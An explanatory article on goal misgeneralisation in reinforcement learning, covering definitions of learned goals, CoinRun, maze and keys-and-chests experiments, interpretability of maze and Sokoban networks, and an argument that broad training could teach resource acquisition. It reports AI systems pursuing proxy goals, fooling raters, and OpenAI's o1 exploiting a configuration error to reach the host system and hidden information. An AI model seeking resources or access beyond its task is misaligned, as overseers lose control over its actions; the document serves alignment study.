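# How AI systems can learn goals that differ from their training goals, and the part played by broad tasks and long time horizons

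## Rewards, learned goals and proxies

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a trained AI system competently pursues a goal its developers did not intend, even though they scored its behaviour correctly throughout training. It usually happens because something the developers did not care about accompanied success so reliably in the training data that pursuing it worked as well as pursuing success. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a small case in which an agent that had always found a coin in the same place kept going there after researchers moved the coin.

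A larger worry is that systems trained on many kinds of task, some of them long, might come to pursue money, computing power or influence, which help with a great many tasks, instead of what their developers wanted. How likely this is depends on what training does to a system and on what it means for a system to have a goal. It also depends on what "broad" and "long-term" mean, because people use each term in several ways.

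### How reward changes a policy

Most of the argument concerns reinforcement learning, which trains a system by scoring its repeated attempts at a task. The trained system is called a policy, a rule that turns observations into actions. In current systems the policy is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Each attempt at the task, from start to final scoring, is called an episode. The reward function, which scores the behaviour, may be a few lines of code, a group of human raters, or another network that imitates such raters. An algorithm then adjusts the weights so that the actions that preceded a high score become more likely in similar situations.

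REINFORCE, one of the simplest of these algorithms, makes the following change after each episode:

Δθ = α (R − b) Σ ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the weights, and π(a | s) is the policy's probability of taking action a in situation s. The sum runs over the steps of the episode. R is the total reward, b is a baseline such as the average reward of recent episodes, and α scales the change in the weights. The gradient, ∇ log π(a | s), is the direction in which a small change in the weights most increases the probability of the action the policy took. The algorithm moves the weights in that direction after an episode that scored above the baseline, and in the opposite direction after one that scored below it.

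The reward function enters this expression only as the number R, and the rule that produced R stays outside the network. The update strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded actions, and those computations may track something quite different from what the reward function checks.

In an invented example, a company trains a delivery robot in a mock-up street. In every episode, the robot collects one parcel and has twenty minutes to leave it on the right doorstep. The reward function gives 1 if the parcel's final position matches the address on its label, and 0 otherwise. The staff who run the street habitually leave a lamp on in the destination house so that they can find it themselves. After thousands of episodes, the robot delivers every parcel correctly.

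A robot could achieve that record by matching labels to house numbers or by heading for the lit window. Early in training, a robot that happened to drift towards a bright window received a reward, and the algorithm strengthened that tendency. Later training didn't weaken it, because the lit house was always the right one. The reward function would have given 0 for delivering a parcel to a lit but wrong house, but this never happened in training, so it never affected the robot's weights.

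The intended goal here is to deliver to the addressee. Delivering to the lit house is a proxy, which coincided with reward in training but was not what the developers wanted. A real street on a winter evening, with lamps in a dozen windows, is a distinguishing situation because pursuing the proxy there leads to a different score than pursuing the intended goal.

A policy could also learn to aim at reward itself. Language models learn what "reward" means from their training text before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have computations about reward that the algorithm can strengthen. But this is only one possible result of training, so the claim that a policy aims at reward needs evidence beyond the fact that developers used a reward function.

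### What counts as a learned goal

A system can serve a purpose without pursuing a goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle, as people designed it to, but does not search for ways to do so. The paper counts a system as an optimiser only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside the system.

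That is a demanding standard, and it is hard to say exactly what would meet it in a neural network. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) therefore use a looser one in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. They count a policy's favoured outcomes as its goals if the policy consistently selects its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to those outcomes. The conference version (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) breaks this into three conditions. The policy must represent outcomes that it could influence, represent predictions about which high-level actions lead to which outcomes, and consistently use both to choose its actions.

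A robot that meets these conditions represents something like "parcel at the lit house", predicts that the left-hand pavement leads there, and takes that pavement because of the prediction. A robot that only steers towards the brightest patch in its camera image meets none of the conditions, but it could make the same journeys in the mock-up street.

PlaNet, the agent Ngo and colleagues use to illustrate the definition, has learned models that estimate the current state of the environment, predict how actions will change it, and predict the reward of the resulting states. At each step PlaNet generates many sequences of actions, predicts their results, estimates the total reward of each and refines its plan. In a delivery robot of this design, the lit-window proxy would be in the learned reward model. Better predictions about traffic, kerbs and garden gates would normally make a robot less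 clumsy in new places, but they would also make this one more efficient at reaching the wrong houses, so they can make goal misgeneralisation worse.

Many policies consist of a single network with no such labelled parts, and the evidence that they meet the definition is piecemeal. Ngo and colleagues cite work that found neurons tracking events such as the capture of a flag in a policy that plays a first-person shooter game, and human chess concepts such as king safety in the game-playing program AlphaZero. These findings are evidence about whether policies represent outcomes, while signs of learned planning come mostly from simpler settings. Ngo and colleagues call the extent of such planning an open question. Their argument relies on the expectation that training will tend to produce more planning, because it is an efficient way to do many useful tasks, especially long ones.

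### Why behaviour does not settle the matter

Experimenters often define goals by a network's behaviour rather than its internals. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines a policy's behaviour as consistent with a goal in some setting if the policy performs the corresponding task well there without further tuning. This definition doesn't require the policy to represent the goal internally, and the same behaviour may be consistent with several goals. That makes experiments feasible, but a demonstration of goal misgeneralisation in this sense need not show a learned goal in the sense of Ngo and colleagues.

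The ambiguity can remain even when every training label is correct. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of an agent that learns to predict whether computer code is correct. One policy predicts the correct label, while another predicts the label that a human engineer would give. Both are optimal on the training data, and they differ only on code that fools the engineer. Adding more examples of the same kind would not distinguish them.

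Which of the candidate goals an agent learns then depends on something other than reward. Shah and colleagues point to random effects, such as the network's starting weights, and to inductive biases, which make a particular architecture and training method find some solutions more readily than others. A lamp in a dark street is probably easier to pick out than a house number, which would favour the proxy. The outcome is at least partly predictable. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers agents from more than 100 different training pipelines, each tested in over 250 unfamiliar environments. The paper's method for predicting an agent's behaviour from its training pipeline fits the results well.

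A distinguishing situation can rule out some explanations of a robot's behaviour and leave others. If the robot goes to lit houses in a real street, it isn't matching addresses, but it might be planning routes to them or merely steering by brightness. Closing the pavement would help distinguish these two explanations, because a robot that works out a detour to the lit house gives better evidence of a learned goal than one that pushes against the barrier.

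### Wrong rewards and wrong generalisation

The lit-window robot went wrong even though its reward was correct. Reward misspecification is a different fault, in which the reward function gives a high score to some unwanted behaviour. Ngo and colleagues describe a case in which human raters rewarded a simulated claw for grasping a ball. The policy learned to place the claw between the ball and the camera, which looked like a grasp. The raters gave it high reward, so more of the same feedback would only have reinforced the behaviour.

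Incompetence is a separate kind of failure. A delivery robot that falls over in snow has failed to carry its skills into a new setting, and we can explain that without reference to its goals. Shah and colleagues use the term "goal misgeneralisation" only when the system is also capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would bring out that ability. By their standard, a robot that never learned to read addresses is a doubtful case.

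Many writers describe the contrast between bad rewards and bad generalisation as one between outer and inner alignment. Hubinger and colleagues, who introduced the terms, defined them narrowly. Outer alignment means matching the training objective to what the programmers intend, and inner alignment means matching a learned optimiser's objective to the training objective. Their inner problem therefore arises only if training has produced an optimiser, which they define strictly. Later usage is looser. Ngo and colleagues use "the inner alignment problem" to mean the problem of ensuring that policies learn desirable goals. *Outer vs inner misalignment* classifies failures by their main cause, calling them outer if that cause is incorrect training rewards and inner if it is inductive biases. The causes can also combine. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that developers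 may specify a goal imperfectly and the system may then generalise badly from it.

Some failures are hard to classify even when all the facts are known. Suppose that recipients supply the robot's reward by tapping "received" on its screen, and that only true addressees tapped during training. Later the robot takes parcels to strangers who are glad to tap. If the reward function was "the addressee has the parcel", the reward was right and the goal generalised wrongly, but if it was "somebody taps", the reward was wrong from the start. Both descriptions fit the training record. A cleaner test is whether the rewards the developers actually gave in training were correct. Here they were, so this is goal misgeneralisation.

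### Means, ends and useful proxies

The robot also has to keep its battery charged. Charge is an instrumental goal if the robot seeks it only because a flat battery would stop it delivering. If the robot would still seek charge when no delivery could benefit, charge has become a final goal, something it pursues for its own sake. Every episode in the mock-up street contains a delivery, so it may be impossible to tell there which kind of goal the robot has.

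Ngo and colleagues do not state this difference explicitly in their definition. They suggest reading "consistently" to mean that the policy pursues the outcome even when achieving it serves no further goal. Under that reading, only final goals qualify.

Battery charge helps bring about success on any street, whereas the lamp only happened to accompany success on one. Resources in general are also useful in many settings, which is why Ngo and colleagues suggest that training on many real-world tasks could consistently reinforce a goal of acquiring them.

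### Five things that "broad" and "long-term" can mean

| Property | What it measures | For the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of training tasks | How much the tasks and environments differ from one another | One mock-up street, or a thousand towns and other jobs besides |
| Openness of the assigned objective | How many different courses of action could satisfy it | "Take this parcel to number 12", or "run the town's deliveries well" |
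| Episode length | How much time passes before the final score | Twenty minutes, or a year |
| Range of planning | How far ahead the policy's predictions reach when it chooses an action | The next junction, or next winter |
| Scope of the learned goal | How far in time, scale and kind of situation the policy goes on pursuing the outcome | This parcel, or every parcel anywhere |

"Broad" usually refers to variety or openness, "long-term" to episode length or planning, and either word may refer to scope. Any of these properties can easily occur without the others. A thousand different two-minute errands are varied, but each is short. A year on a single postal round is long, but a policy might complete it without planning, by reacting to one doorstep at a time. A chess program can search many moves ahead for a goal that doesn't extend beyond the game.

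A misplaced goal is dangerous because of its scope, which is also the property that is hardest to infer from training. Ngo and colleagues call a goal broadly scoped if it applies to long timeframes, large scales, wide ranges of tasks or unprecedented situations. They also count a goal as broader if the policy would pursue it to an extreme extent, or even when its actions have only a small chance of making a difference. They point out that a policy with short runs might still pursue a long-term goal. It might reason about consequences after its own run ends, and might start new copies of itself that share the goal, much as people who live for decades sometimes work towards results centuries away.

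In experiments, lengthening training episodes can also make them more varied. Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields after it had destroyed the monsters that made shields useful. Training on 100-step episodes prevented this because the added steps included periods without monsters.

Developers who want generally useful systems train them on varied tasks, with open objectives and long episodes. Varied tasks select against proxies like the lamp, which work in only one place, but not against results that help almost everywhere. Long episodes and open objectives make those results useful more often and favour policies that plan. Ngo and colleagues expect that, other things being equal, policies will learn the goals that correlate most consistently with reward. A widely useful result could therefore become a final goal, alongside the intended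 one or in place of it. If that goal has wide scope, the policy will keep pursuing it in larger settings and over longer periods than any the developers scored. The argument could fail if varied training includes situations that expose the proxy, if the policy values the result only as a means, or if its goal ends with the task.

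## Experiments in which agents competently pursued the wrong goal

For some years goal misgeneralisation was only a prediction. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) gave the first explicit demonstrations, using agents that play simple video games. The group published a revised version as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022). The networks were tiny by present standards. The maze-solving ones had about 3.5 million weights, and each training run took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. But the games make it easy to see what the agent should have done, and other researchers have since retrained such agents or examined their networks to find out what they had learned.

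### Lost skills and misdirected skills

In the slides for their conference talk, Langosco and colleagues illustrate a loss of skill with a game-playing agent whose visual input they corrupted by changing the contrast. Koch and colleagues consider misdirected skills more dangerous than a loss of skill. An incompetent agent can cause accidents, but a competent agent with the wrong objective can do arbitrarily badly as measured by the true reward, and it becomes more dangerous as its skills improve.

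To separate the two failures, we need a rule for when an agent has a goal at all. The 2021 paper relied on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", under which a system has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps us predict what it will do. The 2022 version turned this into a calculation, using a method that Laurent Orseau and colleagues had published in 2018. The calculation compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, which is the record of an agent's moves:

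p_agt(τ) = Σ_R η(R) ∫₀¹ p_ε(τ | R) dε

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d η(d) ∫₀¹ p_ε(τ | d) dε

The term p_agt is the probability of the trajectory if the system is an agent with some goal R, such as reaching a particular square. The agent takes the best step towards R, except for a fraction ε of the time, when it moves at random. The term p_dev is the probability of the trajectory if the system is a device that follows a fixed table d, which lists one reaction to each possible observation, again with a fraction ε of random moves. Both expressions average over all values of ε, and η gives equal weight to each possible goal or table. Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralisation when the agent explanation fits the trajectory better than the device explanation but the policy earns low reward.

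The experiments used artificial journeys across a 20 by 20 grid, where a device could observe only the type of cell directly ahead. One kind of walker takes the shortest path to the square where the goal used to be, from any starting point. A single goal predicts every step of that walk, while a table of reactions to the next cell does not. Another kind of walker wanders at random for fifty steps and reaches the old goal only if it crosses a route it already knows. Most of those steps fit no goal, so calling this walker an agent explains little of its behavior.

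*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition formally specifies goal-directedness but not how low the reward must be. This omission matters little when an agent runs past the only thing that earns reward, but it matters more when the agent still does most of its job. The calculation also concerns only the best short description of the agent's movements, so it would give the same answer for all the many ways a network could produce them.

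### CoinRun

CoinRun is a two-dimensional platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level, sees the screen as pixels, and must get past monsters and other obstacles to a coin, which is the only source of reward. Koch and colleagues trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the far right. They then tested it on new levels with the coin in a random but reachable place. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. It collected some coins by bumping into them on the way.

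The group then trained agents with the coin in a random position in 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10% of levels, and tested them all on levels where its position was always random. The agents ignored the coin less often as this percentage grew, and 2% was enough to cut the rate to about a third. They also died or got stuck more often, which the group counted separately, so the rate of collecting coins rose by less than the rate of ignoring them fell. Still, the improvement took very little contrary evidence, so an inability to recognise coins was evidently not why the original agent ignored them.

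Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm. As a check, they made the coin invisible, and their original agent earned almost exactly the same reward as before, so it had collected coins only by accident. The same may be true of the standard agent in *CoinRun* (2023), a trial of one proposed remedy. That agent did 3.63% better than it would have by ignoring the coin, but perhaps only because it avoided monsters and lava.

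Koch and colleagues examined what the agent had learned in place of "get the coin". Its network had two outputs, a policy that chose the moves and a critic that estimated how much reward was still to come. The training algorithm used the critic's estimates to judge which moves had turned out better than expected, but the policy did not use them to choose moves. The researchers mapped which pixels most influenced the critic's estimate. In both the training and the test levels, the wall at the end of the level had a large influence, while the coin, the enemies and the saws did so only occasionally. In a single run on a test level, the estimate rose far more as the agent approached the end wall than it did near the coin.

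Jacob Hilton and colleagues had earlier inspected a CoinRun network and found that the coin raised the network's value estimate. But they had used ordinary levels, where the coin is always beside the end wall. When Koch's group moved the coin, most of the effect disappeared. Inspecting a network does not resolve the ambiguity in its training data if researchers examine only its responses to that data.

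In a further test, the group made the end wall permeable, and the agent kept going through it in all 114 trials. This suggests that the policy had learned to keep moving right, and that only the critic's value estimates depended on the wall. If so, two parts of one network, trained together on the same rewards, had learned different proxies. The 2021 paper describes the agent's objective as "Reach the end of the level", which fits the critic better than the policy that controlled the agent.

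### Two mazes

In the first maze experiment, the agent had to find a piece of cheese, which was always in the upper right corner during training. At test time the cheese could be anywhere, but the agent still went to the corner. As in CoinRun, it had learned to pursue a position instead of an object. Koch and colleagues suggest that networks tend to learn such proxies because the actions they require are simpler to work out, as going up and to the right is simpler than finding cheese.

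The second maze experiment removed the positional cue by placing a yellow gem at random locations during training. The group then offered the agent a choice between a yellow star and a red gem, and it went to the star almost every time. In the 2022 version, which used a different pair of objects, the agent chose the one with the familiar colour in 89% of 102 trials. The training reward did not distinguish colour from shape, because the two had always gone together, so choosing the star was a mistake only if the developers wanted the agent to seek gems.

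Later work has not supported the idea that such agents prefer colour to shape. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents on a simplified version of the game and observed them for more than 10 million episodes. The agents had learned to detect the target through one colour channel (one of the components that make up a colour image). Which channel they used was arbitrary, and retraining with only the random seed changed could reverse an agent's preference. A few seeds produced agents that behaved quite unlike the rest.

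*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* found the opposite tendency. Its maze agents learned to reach objects with a particular shape and colour. When they met unfamiliar objects, shape usually guided them more than colour did. Some agents trained first on one target and then on another, and features of the first target still attracted them after the second stage, even when those features were no longer related to reward. The original experiments could not have shown this. The study covers one type of network in small mazes, with one random seed per agent. But if the effect of earlier training is more widespread, an agent's goals depend on its whole training history, and testing only the final stage would miss part of the explanation.

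### Keys and chests

In the group's remaining experiment, which Matthew Barnett had proposed in 2019, the proxy was a real means to the intended goal, whereas the coin, the corner and the colour yellow had only happened to coincide with reward. The agent moves through a maze containing keys and locked chests. It picks up a key by walking over it, and each chest it opens uses up one key. Only opening a chest earns reward.

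There were twice as many chests as keys during training, but twice as many keys as chests at test time. The agent could still open chests, but it went out of its way to gather every key before it opened the last one, although half the keys were now useless. Its average reward was much lower than in training. The game displays the keys the agent is carrying in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to reach those pictures while chests remained unopened.

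Some arithmetic shows why training had not discouraged this. Suppose a maze contains c chests, and the agent collects j keys and then opens as many chests as it can. The number it opens is

min(j, c)

With 3 keys and 10 chests, each key lets the agent open one more chest, so an agent that values every key does as well as one that works out how many it needs. With 10 keys and 3 chests, only the first three keys are useful, and collecting the other seven takes time. The training algorithm discounted reward by a factor of 0.999 per step, so a 100-step detour to fetch useless keys reduces the value of each unopened chest by about a tenth.

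Those numbers of keys and chests come from Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), who rebuilt the game in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* to test a way of choosing training levels. They define a level as non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. Mazes with scarce keys nearly meet this definition if the proxy rewards collecting keys as well as opening chests. They don't meet it exactly because an agent that gathers all its keys first may reach its first chest later than necessary, and the discount slightly penalises the delay.

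The proxy must include chests, because an agent that cared only about keys would have earned no reward in training, and the algorithm would have had nothing to reinforce. Koch and colleagues describe the objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. The agent still valued opening chests, the intended goal, but it gave too much weight to keys, which were only a means of opening them.

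The agent kept pursuing keys after they could no longer help, as one would expect if keys had become a final goal. But it could also have valued keys only as a means and falsely believed that another key always helps. To recognize that a key is surplus, the agent must compare the keys it holds with the chests that remain, and no training level required that comparison. Giving the agent a little practice at counting, or putting it in a maze with keys and no chests, might help separate the two explanations. If it still made detours for keys in a maze without chests, the case for a final goal would be stronger, though this would not rule out a simple attraction to anything that looks like a key.

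The incident with the displayed keys is some evidence of that simple attraction. Walking towards pictures of keys already in the inventory cannot help the agent open more chests or collect more keys, and an agent with an accurate model of the game would know this.

Shah and colleagues' shield-collecting agent is a similar case. It received a reward of 1 for eating an apple, −1 for colliding with a monster, and nothing directly for picking up a shield. After the monsters were gone, it collected more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on full-length games, but it did not always prefer shields to apples.

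In both games, agents still sought, to some extent, something that had been useful throughout training after the conditions that made it useful had disappeared. The larger worry about money and computing power depends on this happening. But keys and shields are each useful in only one game and lead almost directly to reward, and the researchers chose test conditions that would expose any excess pursuit of them. The experiments make it credible that an agent could come to pursue a means as a goal, without showing how often this would happen or whether it would happen with resources that help in many different tasks.

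### Trees, a bad guide and an arithmetic problem

Koch and colleagues made each change between training and testing themselves. Shah and colleagues wanted to show that the problem was broader. Their definition covers any learning system, whether or not it uses reinforcement learning, and in one of their examples the agent's own actions caused the change.

One agent earns reward by chopping trees in a small grid world. Trees grow back faster when more of them are standing, so the best policy is to stop chopping when trees are scarce. The agent acts and learns continuously, and its world never resets. At first it moved at random and rarely chopped anything, so there were usually about ten trees. As it improved, its reward rose, and then in most copies of the world it cut down every tree. A long period with almost no reward followed. Eventually the agent learned to leave the trees alone when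 there were six or fewer and to chop readily when there were seven or more, which usually kept between six and nine standing.

Until its reward peaked, the agent was so clumsy that chopping faster was always an improvement, so its experience fitted both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible". As its skill grew, it created a situation in which the two goals called for different behaviour. The reward then corrected the agent, but only because a few trees always grew back. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum rate of regrowth to zero, the agent wiped out the trees for good. It is less clear whether the agent had the wrong goal. It may have had the right goal but not yet learned that felling the last trees would leave it with nothing to chop.

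Another example came from an agent that other researchers had built to learn by imitation. It moves through a three-dimensional landscape and must visit coloured spheres in an order that changes between episodes. The agent earns reward for visiting the right sphere and loses some for visiting a wrong one. During training, a partner that knew the order often went ahead of it and then left partway through the episode. The agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the order once it was alone.

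Shah and colleagues then paired the agent with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed this partner and collected repeated penalties. It scored far worse than a policy that moved at random, even though its observations included the rewards it had just received, so it could in principle have noticed the losses. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This was a failure of skill, and it hurt the score much less, since an agent that does nothing scores about zero. However, the training also included a separate exercise in predicting where the partner was. Nothing rewarded the agent for following, but this exercise may have made the partner unusually easy to follow.

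The remaining clear example involves a prompted language model, with no reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, ten example dialogues in which the computer asked for the values of two unknowns in an expression such as x + y − 3 and then gave the answer. Gopher generalised correctly to expressions with one or three unknowns, but asked needless questions when there were none. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering, although its instructions were to answer once all the values were known. This behaviour is consistent with a goal of asking at least one question first, but equally consistent with copying the format of the examples, all of which opened with a question. Either way, it counts as goal misgeneralisation under Shah and colleagues' definition, which concerns only behaviour.

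Shah and colleagues list another language model, InstructGPT, only as a possible case. Its developers had trained it to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but it gave detailed advice on shoplifting. It may have learned to give informative answers to harmless questions and then done the same with harmful ones. But the developers had told the people who rated its answers to put helpfulness first, so the raters may have favoured such advice. If they did, the reward was wrong, and this is a case of reward misspecification.

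The paper acknowledges that many of its examples were designed to produce goal misgeneralisation, so they provide little information about how likely it is in practice.

### Habit or goal?

These agents may not be pursuing goals at all. Each could instead have a fixed habit, a rule that picks a move based on what the agent sees without predicting where the move will lead. This is probably true of the CoinRun agent, which doesn't need to represent a destination to run right, jump over obstacles and carry on through the wall at the end. Such a habit would not count as a learned goal under Ngo and colleagues' definition.

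A habit would have to be more elaborate in the mazes. Each level is new, so the agent can't reach the corner by repeating memorised moves, and it has to deal with unfamiliar dead ends. But a network could still learn a general rule for finding routes to one particular place without comparing the results of alternative actions.

In a slightly changed maze, the agent goes to the wrong square whether it is acting from habit or predicting outcomes, so the difference matters little there. It matters a great deal for the larger worry that AI systems will pursue money or influence, because that would involve means that were never part of training. A system that predicts outcomes can find other means when the usual ones stop working, while a habit tends to fail.

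One way to look for more than a jumble of habits is to see whether an agent's choices fit together. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* did this for 108 maze agents, by offering each of them every possible pair from a set of 24 objects. The researchers gave each object a score, for each agent, and supposed that the agent would choose object A over object B with probability

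σ(score(A) − score(B))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If an agent's choices went in circles, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, then no set of scores could describe them. In fact, scores fitted to some of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the pairs that the researchers had held back. Nothing in the training required this, since the agents had only ever needed to find one target at a time. It is good evidence that their preferences form a rough ranking. But an agent that is simply drawn more strongly to some shapes and colours than to others would have a ranking too, so coherence alone cannot show that it predicts outcomes. For that one has to look at the network.

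### Inside a maze-solving network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined one of the maze networks that Langosco's group had trained. During this network's training, the cheese had appeared anywhere in the top right five-by-five region. The researchers collected about 5,000 new mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the top right corner diverged at some point, so the agent had to choose between them.

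The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so it had not simply swapped one goal for another. This makes sense, because in training it had to get to the right region and then find the cheese there. Three measures of distance correctly predicted the outcome in a given maze 82.4% of the time. The agent was more likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was close in a straight line, even after the researchers controlled for walking distance. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals depending on context, and that seeing cheese nearby activates the pursuit of it, though a sceptic might call this a reflex.

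The results from inside the network are harder to explain in that way. The researchers examined 128 channels about halfway through the network, each a grid of numbers laid out like the maze, and found 11 that marked where the cheese was. They then replaced the values in these 11 channels with values from a different maze. This changed the agent's most likely move where the routes split in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% of cases when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, but not entirely, through the position of the cheese.

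Mini and colleagues could also redirect the agent by setting a single number, out of 32,768 at that stage of the network, to a high value. The agent then often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the usual path to the top right corner. Moving the real cheese had a stronger effect than any of these edits, so other parts of the network must also track it.

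These findings suggest that the network stores a target's location separately from the skill of getting there. Changing the stored location sends the agent somewhere new, using the same skill. This is closer to having a goal than to having a habit. The study found no representation of what would happen if the agent went left instead of right, so it doesn't show that the network looks ahead.

### Plans in Sokoban

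The best evidence that a network trained by rewards alone can look ahead comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level impossible to finish. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent built without a planning procedure or a model of the game. They asked whether the agent forms and evaluates plans, and whether those plans influence its actions.

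The researchers looked for plans by training simple classifiers to predict, from the agent's internal state, whether the agent would later push a box off each square and in which direction. These classifiers did far better than ones given only the board, so the network must hold information about its own future moves. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is less formal. In some levels, the decoded plan first followed an obvious but blocked route, then changed to a longer one that worked. The agent's plans became more accurate when the researchers made it stand still for five steps before moving.

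The strongest test of whether the agent was planning, rather than acting purely from habit, was to change its plans. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, and edited the agent's internal state so that it represented the long route as its plan. The agent then took the long route in 90 to 99% of attempts, depending on which of the network's three layers they edited. Random edits of a similar size succeeded about 30% of the time. Making the agent push a box along a longer route was harder, with the edits succeeding in 56 to 81% of attempts, compared with 4 to 32% for random ones.

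*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that a network of this general kind represents its actions about 50 steps in advance. Training had also encouraged the network to pace in circles at the start of some levels, which gave it more time to compute. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly explained how the network plans. Some channels store the direction in which a box on each square will move. The connections between these channels encode how each push changes a box's position, which is part of a model of the game. The network uses these connections to extend its plan forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until the parts of the plan meet, and negative values mark the obstacles.

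The Sokoban networks plan and come much closer to meeting Ngo and colleagues' three conditions for a learned goal, but they were doing what their developers intended. The maze network had a partly wrong goal but was not shown to plan. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

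The keys-and-chests agent would be a good place to test whether a system can plan to get keys it doesn't need for opening chests. If researchers could find a planned route to a surplus key in the agent's network, and could redirect the agent by editing that route, they would have shown that it does. If they found only a pull towards the nearest key-shaped object, the sceptic's account would hold for this agent as well.

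## The argument that many tasks teach a goal of acquiring resources

A key is useful in one maze game, but money, information, computing time and other people's cooperation are useful in a great many jobs. A company that wants a general-purpose AI agent will train it on many such jobs. The agent might then treat these resources as the maze agent treated keys, and go on collecting them after they have stopped helping anyone. The argument that this could happen has six steps:

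1. Developers train AI agents to complete many kinds of task reliably and with little help.
2. In many of those tasks, an agent does better if it obtains resources such as money, information, access to computers or influence over people.
3. Agents in training therefore obtain resources and score well, and the training algorithm strengthens the computations that led them to do so.
4. Some of those computations favour obtaining resources in general, beyond what the current task requires.
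5. Few training situations give a lower score for this excess, so the general tendency survives.
6. After training, the agent finds opportunities to obtain resources that its task doesn't require, and takes them.

The first three steps would be true of a well-behaved agent too. If its user asks it to hire a hall, it has to get money and a booking. The problem arises at the fourth step, where acquiring resources changes from a means into something like a final goal.

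Ngo and colleagues base their version of the argument on correlation. The link between resources and reward could persist through varied training that breaks more accidental links, and the policy would then learn acquiring resources as a goal and plan towards it.

Another version of the argument concerns "intrinsic power-seeking", the pursuit of power for its own sake. It assumes less about planning, because the agent needs no long-term goal and no plan for using what it gathers. The agent might care about its users and still keep an old password, or book more server time than a job requires, in case these prove useful. One statement of this version describes the outcome as likely, while another gives it only a decent chance. The weaker wording is easier to defend, because the fourth step is a guess about how neural networks generalise.

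### What training tasks reward

Many training tasks, such as mathematics problems, supply everything the agent needs. A programming task usually comes with the code, a machine to run it on and a time limit, so the agent gathers information by opening files and running tests but has no use for money. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a model that can describe an action can't necessarily perform it, because that also depends on the model's software and permissions. If a training environment has no bank account, the agent can't earn a reward there by adding money to one. A task with a fixed budget may even teach the agent to use resources sparingly.

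In other tasks, such as trading shares, negotiating with suppliers or playing a strategy game, an agent does have to build up resources to do well. Agents also sometimes find resources that nobody meant to supply. Ngo and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that its o1 model found a configuration mistake in its programming environment. The mistake gave the model access to the host system, and through it to hidden information that let the model complete its task in an unintended way. Rewarding episodes like this in training would strengthen a tendency to look for access beyond what the task provides.

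For now, the second step is more plausible for information and access than for money. It becomes more plausible for money and influence as developers train agents on more open-ended jobs, such as running a small business, where nobody has worked out in advance what the agent will need.

Even then, doing what the user asked goes along with reward more consistently than acquiring resources does, since it is rewarded in every correctly scored task, including those that need no extra resources. Ngo and colleagues say in an endnote that a correlation doesn't have to be perfect for training to reinforce the corresponding goal. A policy might learn the misaligned goal that correlates best with reward, together with narrow exceptions for the few cases where the correlation fails. This works if the exceptions are few, but if half of all tasks supply everything the policy needs, a goal of acquiring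 resources with that many exceptions would be hard to tell apart from a goal of acquiring what the task needs.

### "Get resources" or "get what this task needs"

Suppose an agent books server time for a laboratory. A job needs n hours, and the agent books x of the m hours available. Its reward is

R = 1 − b max(0, n − x) − c max(0, x − n)

where b is the penalty for each hour the booking falls short and c is the penalty for each hour left unused. One policy books what the job needs, or as much of it as it can get. Another books every hour available. If m is no larger than n, both policies book all m hours and receive the same reward. If m is larger, the greedy policy loses c(m − n). Training can therefore separate them only in jobs where surplus hours are available and cost something. Most of the training mazes with keys and chests offered no surplus, which is why the agent could learn to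 overvalue keys.

Training can reduce waste even when the penalty for it is small. Suppose greedy booking lowers the reward by 0.04 on average, while luck makes individual rewards vary with a standard deviation of 0.5. After about 300 episodes of each kind of booking, the difference in average reward is as large as its standard error. Long training runs contain many more episodes than that, so they will tend to reduce waste, provided the agent often gets the chance to be wasteful.

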